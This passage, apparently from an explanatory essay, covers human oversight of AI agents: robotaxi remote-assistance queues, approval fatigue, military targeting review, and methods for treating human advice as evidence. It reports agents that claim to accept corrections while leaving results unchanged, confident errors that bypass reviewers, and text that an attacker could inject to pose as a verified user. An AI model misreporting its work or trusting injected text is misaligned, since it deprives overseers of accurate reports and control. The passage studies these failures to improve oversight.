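| 3 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

At three requests an hour each, 129 requests an hour reach an assistant who can answer only 120. The backlog grows by nine an hour and would take 36 minutes to clear after an eight-hour shift. The assistant's performance probably drops even before requests exceed capacity, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

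If all 70 assistants shared one queue, the average wait at 2.5 requests an hour would fall to a second or less, because when one assistant is busy, another is usually free. But sharing would not be enough in the last row, where there is more work than the assistants can do.

These rates are plausible. Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, said in 2023 that its cars typically had a remote assistance session every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported. Waymo's vehicles drive over four million miles a week. At Cruise's rate, each would make 1.6 to 2 requests an hour, averaged over the whole day. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Waymo has fewer assistants per vehicle, perhaps because its vehicles need less help than Cruise's did.

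The ratio of assistants to cars matters more as the fleet grows. Waymo had 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). To keep the February ratio, it would need about 470 assistants on duty. With only 70, each car would have to request help about 15 percent as often as in February to keep the assistants' workload the same.

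Remote assistants can help only with decisions that can wait, however many assistants there are. Waymo's median one-way network delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, but a person who needs 30 seconds to answer takes over a hundred times as long. The vehicle therefore has to respond without their help if a child runs into the road.

### When every vehicle asks at once

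An operator's average workload can be low even if many agents sometimes need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten robots learn manual tasks would be busy only 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, but cautions that this does not limit how many alerts could come at the same time.

Many requests for human help came at once in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended its service in the area.

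Sharing a queue works because vehicles' problems are normally unrelated, but a blackout gives them all the same problem. If 700 vehicles sent requests to 70 assistants at the same moment, and each answer took 30 seconds, the last vehicles would wait four and a half minutes. Stuck vehicles also cause further requests. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free them in a particular order.

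In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded mainly by giving its vehicles information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively and send fewer questions. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where Waymo had thought one worthwhile.

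### Choosing which decisions a person sees

When there are too many decisions to check, someone has to choose which ones get attention. The simplest method is for the agent to ask when it is unsure. The medical-audit agents that Chatrath and colleagues tested worked this way, with cases below a chosen confidence going to a clinician. If the agent handles a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the rest right, overall reliability is

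$$R = ca + (1-c)h$$

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers were right 90 percent of the time. Since the agents never did better than that on the cases they kept, no choice of confidence threshold could lift the whole system above 90 percent. The agents' confidence scores were also sometimes coarse. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values across the 750 audits, which left few distinct thresholds to choose from.

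The more serious problem is an agent that makes a wrong decision without referring it to a person. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, 100 of them wrong, and refers 500 to a person, including 80 of the wrong ones. The other 20 never reach a reviewer, so hiring more people to review referrals won't catch them. Checking a random 1 percent of the decisions the agent did not refer would turn up one of these errors about every five days. That is far too few to prevent the harm, but it would show that confident errors occur. Waymo's arrangement relies on the vehicle to recognise problems, and nobody is watching for the ones it misses.

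A second method is to send a decision to a person when a lot depends on it, however confident the agent is. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes relying on the agent in safe situations and calling in a human "co-decider" for critical ones. This can catch some confident errors, but the rule needs accurate information about the stakes. A rule that refers every strike near a school to a senior officer won't refer the strike if the map doesn't show the school. Harm can also build up from decisions too small to be referred. An agent that must ask before any payment over $100 can make 500 payments of $90 and spend $45,000 without asking.

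Rules that refer too many decisions to a person can cause approval fatigue. Suppose a software agent asks for permission 150 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who spends 20 seconds reading each request will read for 50 minutes a day and see a harmful one about every seven working days, which is more than five hours of reading per harmful request. Approving without reading gives the right result 999 times in 1,000, so users may well start doing it.

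Reviewing actions in batches reduces interruptions. It can also reveal patterns, such as 500 payments of $90 that each look fine alone. But a person who approves 60 actions in 30 seconds spends only half a second on each. And if the agent acts before the review, the reviewer can't stop it from deleting a database. Batch review therefore suits work that can be undone, such as unreleased code.

The remaining option is to set limits beforehand, such as denying the agent access to the live database or capping its spending at $1,000 a day. These limits work however fast the agent is and need none of the user's attention while it runs. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and the agent can still do harm within the limits. Tight limits also block legitimate work, which tempts people to loosen them. Even so, limits seem the best first choice for actions that nobody can reverse, because the other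 methods depend on a person or the agent recognising the danger in time.

### A thousand targets in a day

In war, commanders often want to act faster than the enemy can respond, which puts pressure on human checks. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software. Over 24 hours, that averages one target about every 86 seconds.

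People may have had more than 86 seconds to check each target, because planners can prepare target lists long before a war and many people can work at once. At 20 minutes a target, about 42 people could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The time people actually spent on each target matters more, but it can't be calculated from the number of strikes.

The elementary school in Minab was hit that day, although Maven's part in the strike is still unclear. If outdated data was to blame, as Keating considers likely, a slower pace alone might not have saved the school, because an old file may not show what a building is used for now, however long a reviewer studies it. The reviewer would need newer evidence, such as a recent photograph, and a fast campaign leaves less time to get it. Palantir reportedly responded with upgrades meant to make the system re-examine its underlying intelligence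 before it recommends a target. That may help, but it is another automated check and gives people no extra time.

The allegations about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, concern human review more directly. Israel's +972 Magazine reported that, early in the Gaza war, military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choice of suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Its sources, unnamed intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

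If the account is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list could have been wrongly identified, and a 20-second check would have been unlikely to find them. At that speed, one officer could check 1,000 names in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take 21 officers one shift, and a large army could surely spare them. On that account, commanders chose to make the check short, and they would not necessarily have made it longer if the machine had been slower.

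## How a human suggestion can change an agent's decision

A person who has time to study an agent's decision and has information the agent lacks still needs a way to change that decision. The person can override it or make a suggestion. To use a suggestion, the agent has to combine it with its own information, and most agents have no obvious way to do that.

### Why advice is hard to use

A commander might tell the search robot, "Try the other side, the neighbour says he sleeps there." The robot can only enter a wing, listen or turn back, so someone has to translate the sentence into one of those actions or into a change in the robot's belief. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, faced a version of this problem in a simulator where five drones defend an airport. Their operators clicked points on a map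 for a drone to fly to, but the drone's policy only controlled which way it turned at each moment. Software therefore had to convert the human flights into turns before the drones could learn from them. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) instead has advisers write in a small formal language, in which they can mark a map square as probably bad. Software then adjusts how likely the agent is to move there. The language is precise, but a commander at a fire would have to learn it first.

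An agent cannot use even well-formed advice if it has no input for it. Each airport drone's neural network takes in 12 numbers, which give the drone's position relative to the enemy drone and the restricted zone at three successive moments. If the operator recognises the "intruder" as a routine police patrol, none of these numbers can represent that fact. An engineer could add a thirteenth input, but it would have no useful effect until the network had been trained with advice.

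The person and the agent may also know different things. The commander has heard from the neighbour, but may not know that the robot has just picked up tapping from the east. If the robot simply obeys the commander or ignores the suggestion, it fails to use one of these pieces of information.

Forcing a single action avoids some of these problems, but it can put the agent in a situation it wasn't trained for. If the commander steers a robot trained only on dry floors into a flooded stairwell, the robot will choose its next actions using a policy that was never trained on water. People do take agents to unfamiliar places. In Islam and colleagues' study, the successful flights that people had corrected covered 4,116 more distinct positions than the same number of flights by trained drones alone. A drone can learn from new positions during training, but in a real attack it could end up somewhere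 its behaviour is hard to predict.

Other agents may also be relying on the old plan. If a second robot is searching the west wing because the first one went east, sending the first one west leaves no robot in the east. The airport drones could not directly detect each other, so an operator who moved one could open a gap that the other four had no information about.

### Commands that come too early

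Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied how a sensible command can do harm when the agents are still carrying out the previous one. They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped.

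The operator broadcast a direction, and each robot misjudged it by a different random amount. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, until all the robots in a connected group were moving the same way. Each new command introduced new errors and restarted the process. If agreement takes 20 seconds and the operator sends a new direction every 15 seconds, the robots never agree. Walker and colleagues use the term *neglect benevolence* for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone long enough to settle.

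Their evidence for it is indirect. In one condition, messages took ten seconds to travel each way, so operators had to wait to see what a command had done. They sent about 18 direction commands instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found an average of 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9 without the delay. A display that predicted the robots' positions raised the average to 18.9. The experiment therefore supports the claim that frequent commands break up a swarm, but not that people who command less often find more targets.

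The theory is better supported. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that showing them how closely the robots agree helps.

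### Treating a suggestion as evidence

In Asmar and Kochenderfer's method, an agent that plans with an explicit belief treats a suggestion as another observation of the world, much like a sound from the microphone. A commander is more likely to suggest going west if the casualty is in the west wing, so the suggestion should raise the robot's probability for west. The robot then applies its usual policy to the new belief. It needs no separate rule for taking advice, and the commander doesn't have to describe everything they know.

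Let $b_{t-1}$ be the robot's previous belief, $a_{t-1}$ its last action, $z_t$ its latest sensor reading and $g_t$ the suggestion. The new belief in each state $s$ is

$$b_t(s) \propto p(g_t \mid s)\; p(z_t \mid s, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s'} p(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

The robot uses the sum to predict how the world may have changed since the last step. The middle term accounts for the sensor reading, as in ordinary belief updating. The only new term is $p(g_t \mid s)$, the probability that the adviser would make this suggestion if $s$ were the true state. The symbol $\propto$ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

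Nobody has a table of what the commander would say in every state, so Asmar and Kochenderfer use the robot's own policy instead. They assume that the commander has the same goal as the robot, and would therefore mostly suggest the action that the robot's policy would choose if the true state were known. They give two versions of this assumption.

The *scaled rational* model gives probability $\tau$ (tau) to the action $\pi(s)$ that the robot's policy would pick in state $s$, and divides the rest equally among the other actions. If $|A|$ is the number of actions,

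$$p(g \mid s) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } g = \pi(s) \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\tau}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So $\tau$ works as a measure of trust. The *noisy rational* model also considers how bad each mistake would be:

$$p(g \mid s) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,g)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. When $\lambda$ (lambda) is zero, every suggestion is equally likely, so advice carries no information. As $\lambda$ rises, the modelled adviser becomes more likely to suggest the best action.

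### "Go west"

The search robot has four actions: enter the east wing, enter the west wing, listen, or return to the entrance. Suppose the penalty for a wrong turn is now only 5 points, because the casualty is not badly hurt. With the beliefs used here, that penalty is low enough that the robot's best action is to go straight to the likelier wing. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the casualty being in the east wing and 0.3 to the west, so it is about to go east. The commander says to go west, and the robot's trust is 0.75.

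If the casualty is in the west wing, the scaled rational model gives this advice a probability of 0.75. If the casualty is in the east wing, the advice is one of three possible mistakes, so its probability is 0.25 / 3, or about 0.083. The new belief in west is

$$b(\text{west}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.083 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

The robot goes west. If it had already heard several sounds from the east and assigned west a probability of only 0.05, the same advice would raise that probability to 0.32, and the robot would keep its plan. The advice multiplies the odds of west by nine in both cases, and the robot's decision depends on its initial odds.

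Advice can also change a decision without the robot following it. With the original penalty of −100 for entering the wrong wing and one action left, the robot would enter the east wing if it were 95 percent sure of east. After the commander says west, it is only 68 percent sure of east. It needs to be 90 percent sure to enter, so it stays out of both wings.

The noisy rational model treats advice as stronger evidence when a mistake would lose more points. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and a wrong turn losing 5 points, the advice raises the probability of west from 0.3 to 0.84. If a wrong turn lost only 1 point, the probability would rise to just 0.41, because the commander is more likely to be careless about a choice that hardly matters. This is reasonable if advisers' mistakes are slips, but a commander who has heard a false rumour may suggest the worst action with complete confidence. Neither model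 directly represents an adviser who is wrong about the facts, although a lower $\tau$ or $\lambda$ can roughly allow for one.

### Tests in two small simulated worlds

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, an agent chases an opponent around a grid and can see it only when both are in the same square. The agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 10 for a successful tag, and loses 10 for a failed one. In RockSample, a robot earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the area. It can check rocks from a distance with an unreliable sensor. One version had eight rocks. Another had four, and the robot lost a point each time it used the sensor.

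The adviser was a program that knew the true state and used the same policy as the agent. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average number of suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag | RockSample, 8 rocks | RockSample, 4 rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Obeys every suggestion | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
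| Obeys half of them | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
| Scaled rational, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 (3.1) | 27.4 (6.4) | 16.4 (2.8) |
| Scaled rational, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Noisy rational, λ = 5 | −1.8 (3.2) | 27.5 (7.8) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| Noisy rational, λ = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |

Obeying an adviser who knows everything is hard to beat, but the agents that treated advice as evidence came close, and in RockSample they needed far fewer suggestions. An agent that merely obeys learns nothing about the rocks from a suggestion, so the adviser has to correct it again at the next step. If it instead updates its belief, it can work out that a particular rock is probably good and plan the rest of the trip by itself. Needing a third as many corrections would greatly reduce the work of an overseer with 43 robotaxis to help.

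The researchers then replaced some of the suggestions with random ones. The agent that always obeyed did poorly as the share of random advice grew. Agents that weighed advice could still do better than an unaided agent when more than half of the suggestions were random.

When an adviser is only partly informed, treating the advice as evidence is not always better than obeying it. In the four-rock problem, one adviser started out 75 percent sure of the truth about each rock. An agent that obeyed this adviser scored 13.7, while a scaled rational agent, which treats advice as evidence, scored 14.5 with $\tau$ at 0.75. Another adviser recognised every good rock but started out undecided about the bad ones. An agent that obeyed this adviser scored 16.0, while one that weighed the advice scored 15.1.

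### What the method needs

The tests used only simulated advisers, which chose actions with the agent's own policy, as the method assumes. Most of their mistakes were random or due to missing information. Real advisers can also repeat themselves without new evidence. If the robot gives west a probability of 0.05 and the commander says "west" twice because of one rumour, the formula treats the two statements as separate evidence and raises the probability first to 0.32 and then to 0.81. A designer would need to stop the robot from counting the same reason twice, which is difficult if the commander never states the reason.

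The method also requires the adviser and the agent to share a goal. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that it is not resilient to bad actors, since a hostile adviser could push the agent's belief towards whatever state would make the advice look sensible. An honest adviser with different priorities could cause a milder form of the same problem. The trust setting stays fixed during a run, although the researchers suggest an agent might learn it from experience.

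Perhaps the most serious limit is that the agent needs a usable model of the situation. Suppose the commander sees the roof sagging and tells the robot to return to the entrance. If the robot's model covers only the casualty's location, this advice is equally improbable whether the casualty is in the east or the west, so the robot's belief doesn't change and it continues into the building. Advice can't add a state that the designers left out of the model, so the commander still needs an override for such cases.

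Later work extends the idea to teams. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), several agents infer parts of each other's beliefs from the actions each one suggests. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) applies a similar update to messages in words. The agent estimates how likely a teammate's message would be under each possible division of the work. This estimate helps with both translation and coordination.

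Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, lists how to combine conflicting advice as an open question in the field. Treating advice as evidence gives a starting point. If one firefighter says east and another says west, and the robot trusts them equally, the two suggestions cancel out. If it trusts one more, that person's advice shifts its belief further. Knowing how much trust each person deserves is the hard part.

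### Advice during training

An agent whose policy is a neural network usually has no explicit belief to update. People can instead change the policy by giving feedback while the agent learns. The effect lasts beyond the current decision, but it takes longer to appear, and the agent has to interpret the feedback correctly.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that whether people call an agent's action "good" or "bad" depends on how the agent has been behaving, as well as on the action itself. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In its first two attempts, the dog walked straight through the green squares for some participants, took a safe detour for others, and took the best route for the rest. In the third attempt, every dog took the detour.

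Participants rated each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward), and their ratings of the same step depended on what the dog had done before. The first step of the detour received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from people whose dog had taken the detour before, and −10.8 from people whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues think such feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the agent's current behaviour:

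$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps following its current policy $\pi$. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 2, 6 and 10 points. The middle action has an advantage of +4 for an agent that always picks the worst action, but −4 for one that has learned to pick the best. As the agent adopts the best action, that action's advantage falls towards zero, which fits the way trainers gradually stop praising something the learner already does well.

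Their learning method, COACH, builds this in. If a trainer gives feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, the method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy alone. People also react with a delay of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the researchers' small wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH therefore credits feedback to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and to a fading trail of actions before that.

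The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and going back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes each. With an older method, TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER treats feedback as a sample of how much reward an action deserves, so rewarding the right behaviour could discourage it. After many quick rewards had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, a single, smaller reward for staying lowered the estimated value of staying, and the robot drove off.

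This was more a demonstration than a controlled comparison, since the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when the trainer's feedback follows the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the original method to deep neural networks.

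### Correcting the airport drones

People can also take over when an agent is about to make a mistake, and the agent can learn from what they do. Islam and colleagues call this *policy correction*. Eleven people first controlled the airport's five drones themselves. Later, they watched trained drones and stepped in only when they thought a drone needed help. The researchers collected 500 successful flights of each kind and used them to train new drones, which also learned from their own attempts.

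In the harder of two scenarios, people who controlled all the drones won 64 percent of the time. New drones that learned from corrected flights passed 80 percent within 1,000 training episodes. Drones without examples took far longer, though Islam and colleagues give the number as 3,500 episodes in one place and at least 5,000 in another. The corrected examples also raised performance by about 10 percent over unaided training.

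The saving is smaller than it looks because the 1,000 episodes don't include training the drones that people corrected. In a fairer comparison, new drones that learned from corrected flights still did significantly better than those that learned from 500 flights by trained drones alone. Learning from flights that people controlled entirely gave no significant advantage over learning from flights by trained drones, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two. Islam and colleagues suggest that corrected flights help because they cover more varied situations, which is plausible, though they didn't vary coverage separately.

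Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when correcting than when controlling everything. But they all did the correcting second, so practice could explain some of the difference. The study took place entirely in a simulator with a single enemy drone, but it is decent evidence that occasional corrections are a good way to teach an agent. It did not measure whether one correction helps the drone mid-flight.

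### Correcting a language-model agent in mid-task

Language-model agents seem to remove the first two difficulties, since a user can type advice in ordinary words and the agent takes text as input. Developers rarely specify a programming task fully at the start and refine it as the agent works, according to earlier research summarised in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). In *SWE-chat* (2026), the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and repeatedly corrects the agent's output. Some corrections concern mistakes, but *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people also step in to state preferences they had left out. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to mention the brand until they see the wrong one.

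These agents lack a rule, like Bayes' rule, for how much a message should change their decisions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle new information that arrives mid-reasoning. The researchers altered mathematics and programming problems, let the model work on the altered version, and inserted a correction partway through. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops when the correction came late.

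In one programming problem, a jury gave scores from 0 to $y$, and a correction then changed the lowest score to 1. The model went back and forth between the two versions as if the correction might be the mistake. Wu and colleagues call this "self-doubt" and attribute roughly 80 percent of the errors after such corrections to it. They tried to fix it with a short note, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions, but only partly on harder mathematics and programming.

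Adding the note is like setting the search robot's trust parameter close to 1. That is fine when the message really comes from the user, but an attacker who could insert text might add the same note. The main tests also covered only models whose weights anyone can download, most of them fairly small, because the companies behind the leading models don't let outsiders interrupt the models' reasoning.

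Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested larger models operating websites. Their benchmark has 165 tasks in which a user adds a requirement, corrects an error or withdraws a condition when the agent is about 60 percent of the way through. When the user added a requirement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 44 percent, and Mistral Large 3 about 23 percent. Newer models may well do better. Agents in the comparison runs never received the new information, so the results show that updates help, but not how much receiving them late lowers performance.

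Updates sometimes made agents fail tasks they would otherwise have completed. Zou and colleagues describe this as rare because it happened in only one to five of the 165 tasks for each model. But most tasks would have failed without the update anyway. Mistral's model completed only 14 tasks without the update, and failed 5 of those 14 with it. For Opus, the figure was 1 in 22. Some of these failures may be chance, because agents can behave differently each time they attempt the same task.

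A user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the agent filled in a starting point on a map website. The user then specified a different starting point. In one failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message yet leave the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. An agent that has already acted on an old assumption has to undo the effects of that assumption as well as accept the new one.

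An agent may fail to carry out correct advice. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), an automated adviser intervened when coding agents seemed stuck. Where tasks came out worse after an intervention, the researchers checked the advice against the known solution. In nearly all of these cases, the advice was right but the agent had not followed it properly. *Wink* (2026) reports better results from another automated system used by thousands of developers, with about 90 percent of conversations recovering after a single intervention. Many of those problems may have been easier to fix, such as incorrect tool calls. Software gave the advice in both studies, so the figures may not apply when a person types a hurried, incomplete suggestion.

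In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of language-model agents that ran real experiments on an X-ray instrument for more than 50 hours over three sessions. The scientist asked for 23 changes to how the agents chose their measurements, such as a new objective or search area. A change took a median of 22 minutes to reach the first measurement. Such changes used to take hours at this instrument, but 22 minutes would still be too slow to prevent harm from an agent that can do irreversible damage in seconds.

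The scientist and the agents corrected each other. The scientist once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the agents caught it, so an agent that accepted every human message would have done worse. In another case, the scientist had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart. The setting was correct, but the program that chose the positions wasn't applying it, and another agent had to fix the code.

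*From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes an interface that would make such problems easier to find. A user could change or reject a single step in a coding agent's work, immediately see which later steps it affects, and keep the rest. Without such an interface, users have to check the result themselves, because an agent can confirm a correction that had no effect.

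## Should an agent follow a suggestion it disagrees with?

An agent that can use a person's advice also needs a rule for handling advice that conflicts with its own information. In two well-documented incidents, a flight crew and a road vehicle acted on human advice that was wrong. But in earlier failures of the same company's robotaxis, the machine was wrong and a correct human answer could have helped.

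### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and issues an instruction to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. At this height, the instruction comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

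A single controller in Zurich was handling the area from two screens ten feet apart while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call, without success. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
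| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, which starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 19 | The controller places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, but it is on the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
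| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, he was told that the controller was guiding them down.

That answer followed the Tupolev's operations manual, which described air traffic control as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put TCAS first. According to FlightGlobal, international rules also left pilots free to use their best judgement. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), therefore lists the incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a cause, along with the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to keep descending.

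The planes collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Either source would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed well above it by staying level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wrote to governments within two months, saying that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre against it, even if a controller tells them to. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction, and a crew that manoeuvres against it undoes the coordination between the aircraft. Conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS had already caused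 a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured people on board. The aviation journalist Learmount describes another case, in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb just before TCAS issued an instruction to descend. The 767 missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

ICAO's amended procedures give the machine priority only briefly. ICAO expects pilots to deviate no more than necessary, tell the controller, and return to the controller's instructions once the danger has passed.

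### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan replied "No". The vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

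Five weeks later, Waymo described remote assistance as advice that its system "can decide to use or reject". Aurora's driverless trucks similarly act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and Zoox says that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. In an example from Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, which his office released with Interiano's, an assistant suggested a path around an obstacle, and the vehicle waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

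The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. It asked why the vehicle followed unsafe guidance, whether the assistant had a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation because the network delay is normally a fraction of a second and the vehicle was standing still.

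Markey is right that the case disproves any promise that the vehicles always reject dangerous advice. But it is weak evidence of how often they reject it, because nobody has a reason to investigate a vehicle that ignores a bad suggestion and stays put.

The vehicle may also have had less information to check this advice against. It can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, and it has good reason to refuse if a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, the vehicle asked the assistant for a fact, presumably because its own reading of the bus left some doubt, so it's unclear whether the vehicle disagreed with the answer at all. The published account doesn't give the probability the vehicle assigned to active signals before or after the answer.

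Waymo's vehicles had passed school buses in the autumn of 2025 for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a feature meant to keep the vehicles out of the way of buses. After a software update, some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault. A person who told one of these vehicles to stay there would have been right, but assistants answer requests and don't watch for mistakes.

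Waymo finished installing a software fix for its school bus violations on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents from its earlier investigation happened after the installation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six violations in Atlanta and 19 documented by Austin's school district, including one in which a vehicle moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

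NHTSA still listed its inquiry as open in early December 2026. The NTSB's separate investigation, which covers the remote assistant's answer, has not determined a cause either. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board added an incident from 25 March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

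### Who is right when they disagree

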